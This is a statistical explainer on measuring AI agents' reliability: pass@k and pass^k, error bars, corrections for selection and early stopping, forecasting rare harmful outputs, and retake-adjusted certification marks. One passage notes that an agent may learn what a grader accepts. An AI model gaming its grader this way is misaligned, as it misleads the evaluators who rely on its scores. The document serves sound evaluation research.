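| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy only once in 12 runs, the institute could still have said that the model solved it, but the interval for its success rate would have been 0.2% to 38%. Solving it in every completed run rules out that whole range. Leaving out interrupted runs makes little difference here, since counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval from 72% to about 62%.

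The intervals describe repeated runs on one network under the conditions of the test. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. No security team was watching, so mistakes had no consequences, and the test could not measure how often a live team might have stopped a run partway. Each run was long enough for the model to try an idea, fail and try another, which makes a run similar to a product with built-in retries.

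Some reports of the result picked out the best run, as did the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median was 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest time is still relevant to a risk assessment, because someone could start 12 runs at once and stop them all when the first succeeded. That would cost roughly $600, and succeeding in five hours for only $50 would take luck.

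GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. According to Thesis9, the institute calls the results in general "a floor, not a ceiling" and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### How safety frameworks count attempts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the levels of dangerous capability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI places a model at the highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The definition gives no success rate or number of attempts, so a model that succeeded once in a thousand runs would fit the wording as well as one that succeeded every time.

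Counting a single success is defensible for a threshold, since one success may do great damage. But it lets testers choose the number of attempts, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same model because one made ten times as many attempts. OpenAI dealt with some of this uncertainty by treating the threshold cautiously. Before releasing Astra, it said its early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level.

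AISI states a success rate in its estimates of cyber time horizons, the length of security tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

An attacker who can retry doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of a task's length, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks will succeed 5% of the time on 76-hour tasks. With 59 attempts, an attacker would have a 95% chance of completing a 76-hour task, provided that the model has a 5% chance on that particular task.

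### One failure in 100,000 tasks

The same arithmetic applies to harmful mistakes an agent makes when nobody is attacking it. Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100,000. The chance of at least one deletion is about 10% in 10,000 tasks, 63% in 100,000 tasks, and 99.995% in a million tasks, where the expected number of deletions is ten.

Neither pass@1 nor pass^k describes this risk well. The deletions lower pass@1 by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The chance of a million tasks without a deletion is about 0.005%, and it would still be close to zero with 20 deletions instead of ten. The expected number of failures per million tasks is more useful if the provider counts each kind of failure separately. On ThinkingBox-Bench, even the best agent failed about a third of its attempts, so ten deletions would be hard to notice in a total of 335,000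 failures per million.

How reliable an agent must be depends on how widely people use it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. A billion users who each gave an agent ten tasks a day would see about ten such failures daily.

Ordinary testing cannot measure rates this low. If n independent tasks produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of producing none. Showing that deletions occur in fewer than one task in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tasks without a deletion. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. A fault with a probability of one in 100,000 per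 task would have only about a 42% chance of appearing in 54,000 tasks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that OpenAI's simulations of deployment become less informative as events become rarer.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

A test can provide useful information about rare failures even if none occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it would produce a harmful answer. They then looked at how quickly the highest probability rose as they added queries.

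Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Expected probability for the riskiest query |
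|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The real method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities, not just two points. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. A developer can also use the forecast probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. This calculation is pass@k applied to failures, with a different probability for each query.

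Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

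The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for harmful answers in general.

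Later results are less favorable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method to a set of toxic prompts, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested. The paper proposes training models so that their rare failures follow a more predictable pattern, and reports much better forecasts with little or no loss of performance. A developer would have to do this before release, so it does not help an outside tester evaluating a finished model.

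Other researchers estimate rare failures by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers in 10% of samples, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. A thousand samples will contain about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, so together they count as 0.01 answers in 1,000 samples, an estimated rate of one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 attempts to find one.

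If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered copy rarely does, a small sample will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* identifies this as a main weakness of the technique. With agents, deliberately causing many severe failures can also be dangerous, even in a test, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns.

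### Matching the measure to the purpose

In each row below, k should be a number of attempts that the person concerned could really make or would really need.

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Estimating how often a customer's single request will succeed | pass@1, counting only the answer the product delivers |
| Searching for a proof, design or software flaw with a cheap, reliable check | pass@k, with the cost per success |
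| Choosing tasks for reinforcement learning | pass@k, where k is the number of attempts planned per task |
| Judging what an attacker could do | pass@k for the attacker's likely budget, with the number of successes and attempts |
| Handling the same request correctly for many customers | pass^k |
| Running an agent on a very large number of tasks | Failures per million tasks, for each kind of serious failure |

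## Which statistical methods correct for selection?

No single method corrects for every kind of selection. A margin of error shows how far luck could have moved one score, but it doesn't correct for a developer running ten tests and publishing the highest score. Correcting for that requires a fresh test or an estimate of how much the choice inflated the score. Other methods apply when testers compare many versions at once or stop as soon as a result looks good.

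### A score without a margin of error

A benchmark score is uncertain because attempts vary, and because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. Milletarì and Kundu combine the two in one formula:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within tasks) / number of tasks

The variance between tasks measures how much the success probability p differs from task to task. The variance within a task is p(1 − p) for one attempt, and averaging n attempts divides it by n. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and the score plus or minus about two standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool.

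Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent's success probability p is 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. The average is 0.5 and every task is 0.4 away from it, so the variance between tasks is 0.4², or 0.16. The variance within each task is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the tester makes a claim only about these 100 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so the 0.16 is left out of the calculation.

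| Claim | Standard error, one run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About tasks of this kind in general | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.0 points |
| About these 100 tasks only | 3.0 points | 0.95 points | 0 |

A developer who wants to know whether a rerun would give the same score needs the bottom row, while a buyer with different tasks needs the top one. Repeated runs reduce the buyer's standard error very little, but using the same 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different tasks would cut it to 1.6 points.

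Testers sometimes mistakenly treat ten attempts at each of 100 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks and get a standard error of 1.6 points. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the same mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends averaging the attempts at each task first and calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages.

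A single run can't show how much the score would vary if the agent repeated the same tasks. A score of 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of zero if the agent always passes the same 50, but 5.0 points if it has an even chance on every task. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose repeating only some of the tasks. They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, using 880 tasks and a limit of 1,100 attempts. They used one attempt at every task and a second attempt at 220 randomly chosen tasks. When the repeated attempts mostly agreed with the first, the researchers could justify a narrower interval for the whole benchmark. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly picked attempts for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

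Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it rates more probable, so every chance becomes either 0 or 1. This eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them. The score from a single run is as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces that uncertainty.

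### Small or related sets of tasks

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer tasks it did so even less often.

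If an agent passes 18 of 20 tasks, the usual confidence interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. If it passes all 20, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the agent could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. The Wilson interval is 70% to 97% for 18 passes and 84% to 100% for 20 passes. It assumes independent results, so it is unsuitable for repeated attempts at the same few tasks.

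Tasks from the same source often succeed or fail together. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten from each of ten software projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the score is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for unrelated tasks, so a standard error of 5.0 points becomes 8.4. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which include this effect and are calculated from how much the results in each group tend to fall above or below average together. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

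Clustered confidence intervals need a reasonable number of groups to be accurate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate was accurate throughout. The problem could affect SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 projects.

Testing two agents on the same tasks usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, without extra runs. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, so part of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. If each score has a standard error of 5.0 points, the difference between two unrelated scores has a standard error of 7.1. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting them task by task reduces the standard error of the difference to 5.0. Miller suggests publishing these paired differences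 along with the scores.

### Many comparisons

A developer who tests many versions of an agent will find some that appear better by luck. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), about three of 60 tests at the usual 5% threshold will show an effect even if none exists. With 20 independent tests at that threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

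The standard corrections use p-values. A p-value is the chance that two equally good versions would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose a developer compares ten new versions with the current one. The five lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.0052, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05.

| Method | Rule for ten comparisons | Versions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Accept every p-value up to 0.05 | 5 |
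| Bonferroni | Accept every p-value up to 0.05/10 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the lowest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on, and stop at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the highest rank i whose p-value is at most i × 0.05/10, and accept everything up to that rank | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of at least one false alarm below 5%, no matter how the comparisons are related. Holm never accepts fewer versions than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for a simple yes-or-no decision. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), using Holm changed the final selection because it accepted a candidate that Bonferroni excluded. The two methods often give the same result, as they almost always did in *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of methods for detecting bias in models.

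Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted versions that are false alarms. Its usual guarantee requires the comparisons to be independent or to err in the same direction. In *LLM GerryMandering*, the method detected more of the effects the researchers had planted, but a much larger share of its findings were false. It is better suited to shortlisting versions for further tests than to announcing an improvement.

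Stricter thresholds require more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the Bonferroni correction to 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and calculated that each comparison needed 2.11 times as many test questions. Among the ten pairs separated by two to five points, the correction raised the number too close to call from four to six.

All these corrections require the true number of comparisons, including those with versions the developer abandoned. They also address only whether a version is better, not by how much. A version that passes the strictest test still has an inflated score, because it had to score unusually well to pass.

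### The winner's inflated score

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner using one set of runs and report its score on a fresh set. The developer must report the fresh score however it turns out and must not combine it with the winning score, since averaging the two would keep half the bias.

Using new tasks for the fresh run also removes any advantage the winner had from happening to suit the original tasks. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of self-rewritten instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about six points because the test was small.

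A tester with few tasks can choose a version using one part of them, score it on the other part, and repeat this with many different splits. Zhang and colleagues use a procedure of this kind on a shortlist of versions that the developer has already chosen. It gives each version a weight based on its score on one part of the data, then uses those weights to average the versions' scores on the other part. In their main experiments, a version that scored 60% received only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 50%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average score. A developer who will release only the top version needs a rule that favors high scorers more strongly, or a separate test.

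Shrinkage can correct a winning score without new runs by pulling it toward the average. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so it measures 2.8 points better than the average version. Real differences account for 1²/(1² + 1.5²), or 31%, of the variance in measured scores. The winner's expected true lead is therefore 31% of 2.8, or about 0.9 points, and the other 1.9 points are luck.

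If the developer averaged four runs of each version, the noise would fall to 0.75 points. The winner would appear to be 1.9 points better than average, and its true lead would be 1.2 points. Repeating the runs makes the reported lead more accurate and helps the developer pick a better version.

Shrinkage assumes that both the true scores and the noise follow bell curves, and that the developer knows how wide the curves are. Hu and Tang estimated the widths from the results themselves. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points. But the estimate from any single search was imprecise, and the formula shrank the scores too little when a few versions were extremely bad. The method also fails when a search reuses the same questions in each round, because each new version then competes with one whose score was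 already inflated by luck in earlier rounds.

Readers of a public leaderboard usually cannot rerun the agents, but they may have the results for every task. Xu and colleagues use these results to estimate the inflation of the top score with the bootstrap. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the agents on each draw. They then record how much higher the top agent scored on that draw than on all 500 tasks. The estimated inflation is the average of these differences, scaled down because each draw has fewer tasks than the full benchmark.

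Across 14 benchmarks, this correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues tested it by ranking agents on half the tasks and scoring them on the rest. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The method accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for variation between attempts or for versions that a developer tested privately and never submitted.

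### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the tester fixes the amount of data in advance. If a developer checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

Sequential tests allow for this. A common kind uses e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In one rule that Hu and Tang tested, the gambler starts with $1 and bets only on tasks where the old and new versions of an agent get different results. Each time, the gambler stakes half the money on the new version. The money grows by half if the new version passed and the old one failed, and shrinks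 by half if the reverse happened. The developer accepts the new version when the money reaches $20.

If the two versions are equally good, the bets are fair and the gambler expects to break even. The chance that $1 ever grows to $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that it holds for any stopping time. The developer can therefore check after every task and stop at any point, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach $20, as are ten wins and one loss.

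The size of the bet affects how quickly the test can detect an improvement. If the new version wins 70% of the disagreements, staking half the money each time typically grows it to $20 after about 40 disagreements. If the new version wins only 60%, staking half tends to shrink the money, even though the new version is better. Staking a fifth would instead grow the money slowly, typically reaching $20 after about 150 disagreements. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read price charts, uses a rule that adjusts the stake as results arrive.

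The guarantee covers one version chosen in advance and tested on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the developer first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the tasks. A developer with ten candidates could run a separate game for each on new tasks and raise the target from $20 to $200, which is a form of the Bonferroni correction. Even a valid test may not lead to a better agent. In Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter acceptance rules did not reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

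A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true success rate. A tester can therefore stop whenever the interval is narrow enough, but the intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 100 independent attempts with a success rate near 50%, an ordinary 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate, while a standard confidence sequence tuned for that sample size extends about 15.

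### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success probability, p, and a range around it. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, c successes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task has an estimated p of 4/12, or 33%, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 11% and 61%.

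For a whole benchmark, Hariri and colleagues average these estimates over the tasks. Under a uniform prior, this ranks models in the same order as their average scores. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the Bayesian ranking settled after about 44 attempts per problem on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. But both methods had to match a ranking based on average scores, which favors the Bayesian method. A user who can retry and check the answers may care about a different ranking.

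The uniform prior can badly distort the score when there are few attempts per task. With one attempt, a pass counts as 2/3 and a failure as 1/3, so an agent that passes 90% of the tasks gets an estimate of 63%. On 500 tasks, the calculated range would extend only about two points either side of that estimate, well below the true rate. With 80 attempts per task, as in most of the paper's experiments, the estimate would be 89%. A tester with few attempts should instead use a model that estimates from the data how success probabilities vary across tasks.

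Results from an earlier version of an agent can also serve as a prior. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, this improved rankings when the new version had few attempts, but made them worse as attempts accumulated if the old results carried too much weight. Because a favorable prior can raise a score, a developer should publish the prior before testing.

A Bayesian analysis corrects for selection when its prior describes how much the versions really differ, which leads to the shrinkage calculation above. With a uniform prior, the best of ten versions still looks better than it is. Similarly, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayesian tests are safe against early stopping only under particular conditions.

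### How many runs are enough?

A power analysis estimates how much data a test needs to detect an improvement of a given size. If two agents each make r runs on the same benchmark, the usual formula is

r = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / improvement)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs needed for the range of standard deviations they had measured on SWE-bench Verified.

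| True improvement | Runs per agent if the standard deviation is 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Correcting for selection also increases the number of runs needed. A developer who compares ten versions with the current one and applies a Bonferroni correction needs 15 runs of each to detect a two-point improvement, instead of nine.

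When a test has too few runs, any significant difference it finds is also exaggerated. With one run per agent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, only a difference of at least 4.2 points is significant. If the true improvement is two points, every significant improvement measured will be more than twice that size. Publishing only significant results would therefore inflate the reported gain even if no developer reran a test.

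These numbers apply to claims about the same 500 tasks. The precision of a claim about tasks in general also depends on how many tasks were tested. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6. In another example, where repeated answers add no noise, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions.

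### What no formula can repair

Nobody can calculate the correction without knowing how many attempts the developer made. In the KTH study, the best run of DeepSWE-preview scored 37.0%, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If that had been the only run, the estimate of the agent's average would be 37.0%. If it had been the best of ten runs, the estimate would be about 34.7%, and if it had been the best of 100, about 33.2%.

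Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. More data can even hide the problem. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of about 77% for leading models on SWE-bench and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, a version with regularly updated tasks. The newer tasks may be harder, so the gap does not measure how far models have adapted to the old ones. But sampling error on 500 tasks would explain a difference of only a few points, so a buyer who relied on the interval around 77% would not expect a rate as low as 36%.

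A faulty grader also biases the score, and repeated runs don't remove that bias. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, but the grader rejects 10% of good work and accepts 5% of bad work. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%, and with more runs the average settles near 56% rather than 60%. Evaluators who know both error rates can calculate the true completion rate from the score, but they have to measure those rates by checking a sample of the agent's work. The rates may differ between agents, particularly if one has learned what the grader accepts.

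### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a published score:

- The model, the scaffold, the settings, and the limits on time, tokens and retries.
- The number of tasks, where they came from, and which ones the tester left out.
- The number of runs, and how many other runs and versions the developer tried beforehand.
- The rule for choosing the reported result and for deciding when to stop, with the date on which the developer fixed it.
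- The average score from runs that played no part in the choice.
- The standard error, with a statement of whether it applies to these tasks only or to such tasks in general.
- For a comparison, the paired difference between the agents and its interval.
- For pass@k or pass^k, the value of k and the number of attempts at each task.
- The number of attempts that received no score, and how the tester counted them.
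- The grader's error rates in a sample checked by people.

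## How should a pass mark allow for the number of attempts?

A certificate usually shows only that an agent passed, so a buyer cannot correct for retakes and the certifier has to allow for them when setting the pass mark. If the mark stays the same regardless of how many attempts are allowed, each extra attempt makes an agent below the required standard more likely to pass. The certifier can prevent this by deciding how much risk of wrongly passing such an agent it will accept across all attempts, then setting the mark for each attempt high enough to keep the total risk within that limit.

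A sitting is one official run of a certification test, with one attempt at each task. A product's internal retries count as part of one attempt. A retake is another sitting.

### The standard and the pass mark

The standard is the true success rate an agent must have, and the pass mark is the score it must reach in the test. The two can differ because luck affects the score.

Suppose an airline wants an agent that handles at least 90% of booking requests correctly. The test draws 100 requests at random from a large pool, and the pass mark is 90.

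| True success rate | Chance of passing one sitting |
|---|---|
| 85% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 58.3% |
| 95% | 98.9% |

The false-pass rate, a, is the chance that an agent below the standard passes, and the false-fail rate is the chance that an agent that meets the standard fails. Both depend on the agent's true success rate, so a certifier has to state the true success rate it assumes for each. Here, a is 9.9% for an agent that truly succeeds 85% of the time, and would be higher for one at 89%. An agent that exactly meets the standard fails 42% of the time.

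Raising the mark to 92 cuts the 85% agent's chance of passing to 2.7%, but it raises the 95% agent's chance of failing from 1.1% to 6.3%. A longer test can reduce both errors. With 500 tasks and a pass mark of 450, the 85% agent passes less than once in 1,000 attempts and the 95% agent almost never fails.

### What retakes add

If an agent can take the test m times, and each attempt independently has probability a of passing, the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − (1 − a)^m. This is the pass@k formula applied to a whole test.

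| Sittings allowed | a = 5% | a = 9.9% (the 85% agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 40.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 64.9% |

If retakes are unlimited, a test eventually stops separating good candidates from bad ones. Huynh (1990), in *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted*, showed that under fairly general conditions a candidate below the standard is then certain to pass eventually. Candidates who meet the standard also pass eventually, so the false-fail rate drops to zero.

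Passing in the end can take a great many attempts, though. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) mentions a South Korean woman who passed the written part of her driving test on the 950th try. The test had 40 questions and a pass mark of 60%. If each question had four options, someone who guessed every answer would pass about once in 350,000 sittings. (The paper gives one in 1.7 million, which is the chance of getting at least 25 right, one more than the mark required.) A guesser would have only a 0.3% chance of passing within 950 sittings, so she had probably learned some of the material.

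Retakes matter most for candidates who fall just short. A second sitting raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points for an agent that passes half its sittings, but by only about one point for an agent that passes one in 100.

### Passing without a single failure

Some certifiers may want evidence of very high reliability, such as a success rate above 99%. The simplest test is a run of tasks with no failures allowed. An agent with a success rate of exactly 99% completes n tasks in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so 299 successes in a row show a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence.

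If the certifier allows three sittings, the 99% agent's chance of passing rises to 14%. To bring it back to 5%, the certifier can divide the 5% by three, which is the Bonferroni correction. The agent's chance of passing a single sitting of n tasks, 0.99ⁿ, must then be at most 1.67%, which takes 408 tasks.

| True success rate | One sitting, 299 tasks | Up to three sittings, 299 tasks | Up to three sittings, 408 tasks |
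|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| 99.5% | 22.3% | 53.2% | 34.0% |
| 99.9% | 74.1% | 98.3% | 96.2% |

Retakes can make a test fairer to good agents if the certifier adjusts the pass mark for them. An agent that fails only once in 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the failure rate the standard allows, still fails a single sitting of the 299-task test about a quarter of the time. Allowing three sittings of 408 tasks each cuts that chance to about 4%, without increasing the risk of certifying a 99% agent.

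A single test of 628 tasks that allows up to two failures works about as well as three sittings of 408 tasks. The 99% agent passes it 5% of the time and the 99.9% agent 97%. The three sittings could take as many as 1,224 tasks, but if each sitting ends at the first failure, the 99.9% agent needs only about 485 on average. The choice depends on whether the certifier finds it easier to run one long test or to organize retakes.

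### Why allow retakes at all?

Tests fail competent candidates as well as weak ones. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* examined three student tests in which fewer than 2% of candidates were below the required standard. In each test, more than twice as many candidates failed as were below the standard, and an estimated 60% to 65% of those who failed would have passed an equivalent test.

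On each of the same tests, about a third of the candidates below the standard passed. If every candidate below the standard had the same one-in-three chance on each attempt and could sit a test three times, 70% of them would pass. The figure would be lower if some were much weaker than others.

People can also improve between sittings. McManus and Ludka analyzed the examinations for membership of the United Kingdom's Royal Colleges of Physicians, which have had no limit on sittings since 1999. The data for the first part covered 70,856 sittings by 39,335 doctors, one of whom sat it 26 times. The average doctor started 4.6 percentage points below the pass mark. Compared with the first sitting, typical scores were 4.2 points higher at the second, 7.0 at the third and 9.4 at the fourth, and doctors were still improving at their tenth.

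Luck cannot explain this steady rise, since it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. However, doctors who fail are on average slightly unlucky, so some of the first rise may come from their luck returning to normal. McManus and Ludka also estimated the level at which each doctor's scores would stop rising, and the spread of these estimates implies that about a fifth of the doctors would level off below the pass mark. Those doctors could pass only by luck, and each retake gave them another chance.

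Pass rates can show whether candidates improve between attempts. *Quality control of B-lines analysis in stress Echo 2020* describes a smaller case, a test for people who read ultrasound recordings of the lungs, with a pass mark of 90% and a month's wait before a retake. Of 60 readers, 26 (43%) passed at the first sitting, 24 of the remaining 34 (71%) passed at the second, and the last ten all passed at the third. If each reader's chance of passing had stayed the same, the pass rate should have been flat or falling, because the readers most likely to pass would have left first. It rose, so the readers had become better either at reading the recordings or at taking this particular test.

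If an agent's model, scaffold and settings stay the same between attempts, so does its success probability, and only luck can turn a fail into a pass. The usual argument for letting people retake an examination is that they may have studied since they failed. This applies to an agent only after its developer has changed something. An unchanged agent may still be worth retesting because the first attempt was unlucky, but then there is no reason to ignore the first result.

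### Raising the mark with each sitting

McManus and Ludka conclude that neither a fixed limit on retakes nor unlimited retakes can be justified, and that the pass mark should rise with each attempt, but they don't settle by how much. On the 100-task booking test, raising the pass mark by one task per attempt is enough to keep the 85% agent's total chance of passing below 10%.

| Sitting | Pass mark | Chance that the 85% agent passes this sitting | Chance that it has passed by now |
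|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 92 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 93 | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 94 | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 95 | 0.2% | 9.8% |

The 95% agent is hardly affected, with a 97% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 99.8% chance of passing by the second.

The rule works because the chance of a wrong pass at least halves each time, so the total stays under 10% however often the developer comes back. A certifier can apply the same idea to any test by setting a limit on the total chance of a wrong pass and allotting part of it to each sitting. With a limit of 5%, it might allot 2.5% to the first sitting, 1.25% to the second, 0.625% to the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

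Under this budget, the test that allows no failures needs 368 tasks at the first sitting, 437 at the second, 505 at the third, and about 69 more at each sitting after that. The 99.9% agent has a 69% chance of passing at the first sitting and a 96% chance within three. Its chance within three is almost the same as with three sittings of 408 tasks, but here the certifier doesn't have to decide in advance how many sittings to allow.

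A certifier can also use the same mark for every sitting and set it high enough to allow for the maximum number of sittings. For five sittings of the booking test, a mark of 93 gives the 85% agent a 5.9% chance of passing at least once. But good agents face the higher mark even if they need only one sitting. The 95% agent would fail its first sitting 13% of the time, compared with 3% at a mark of 91.

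### Counting the failed sittings too

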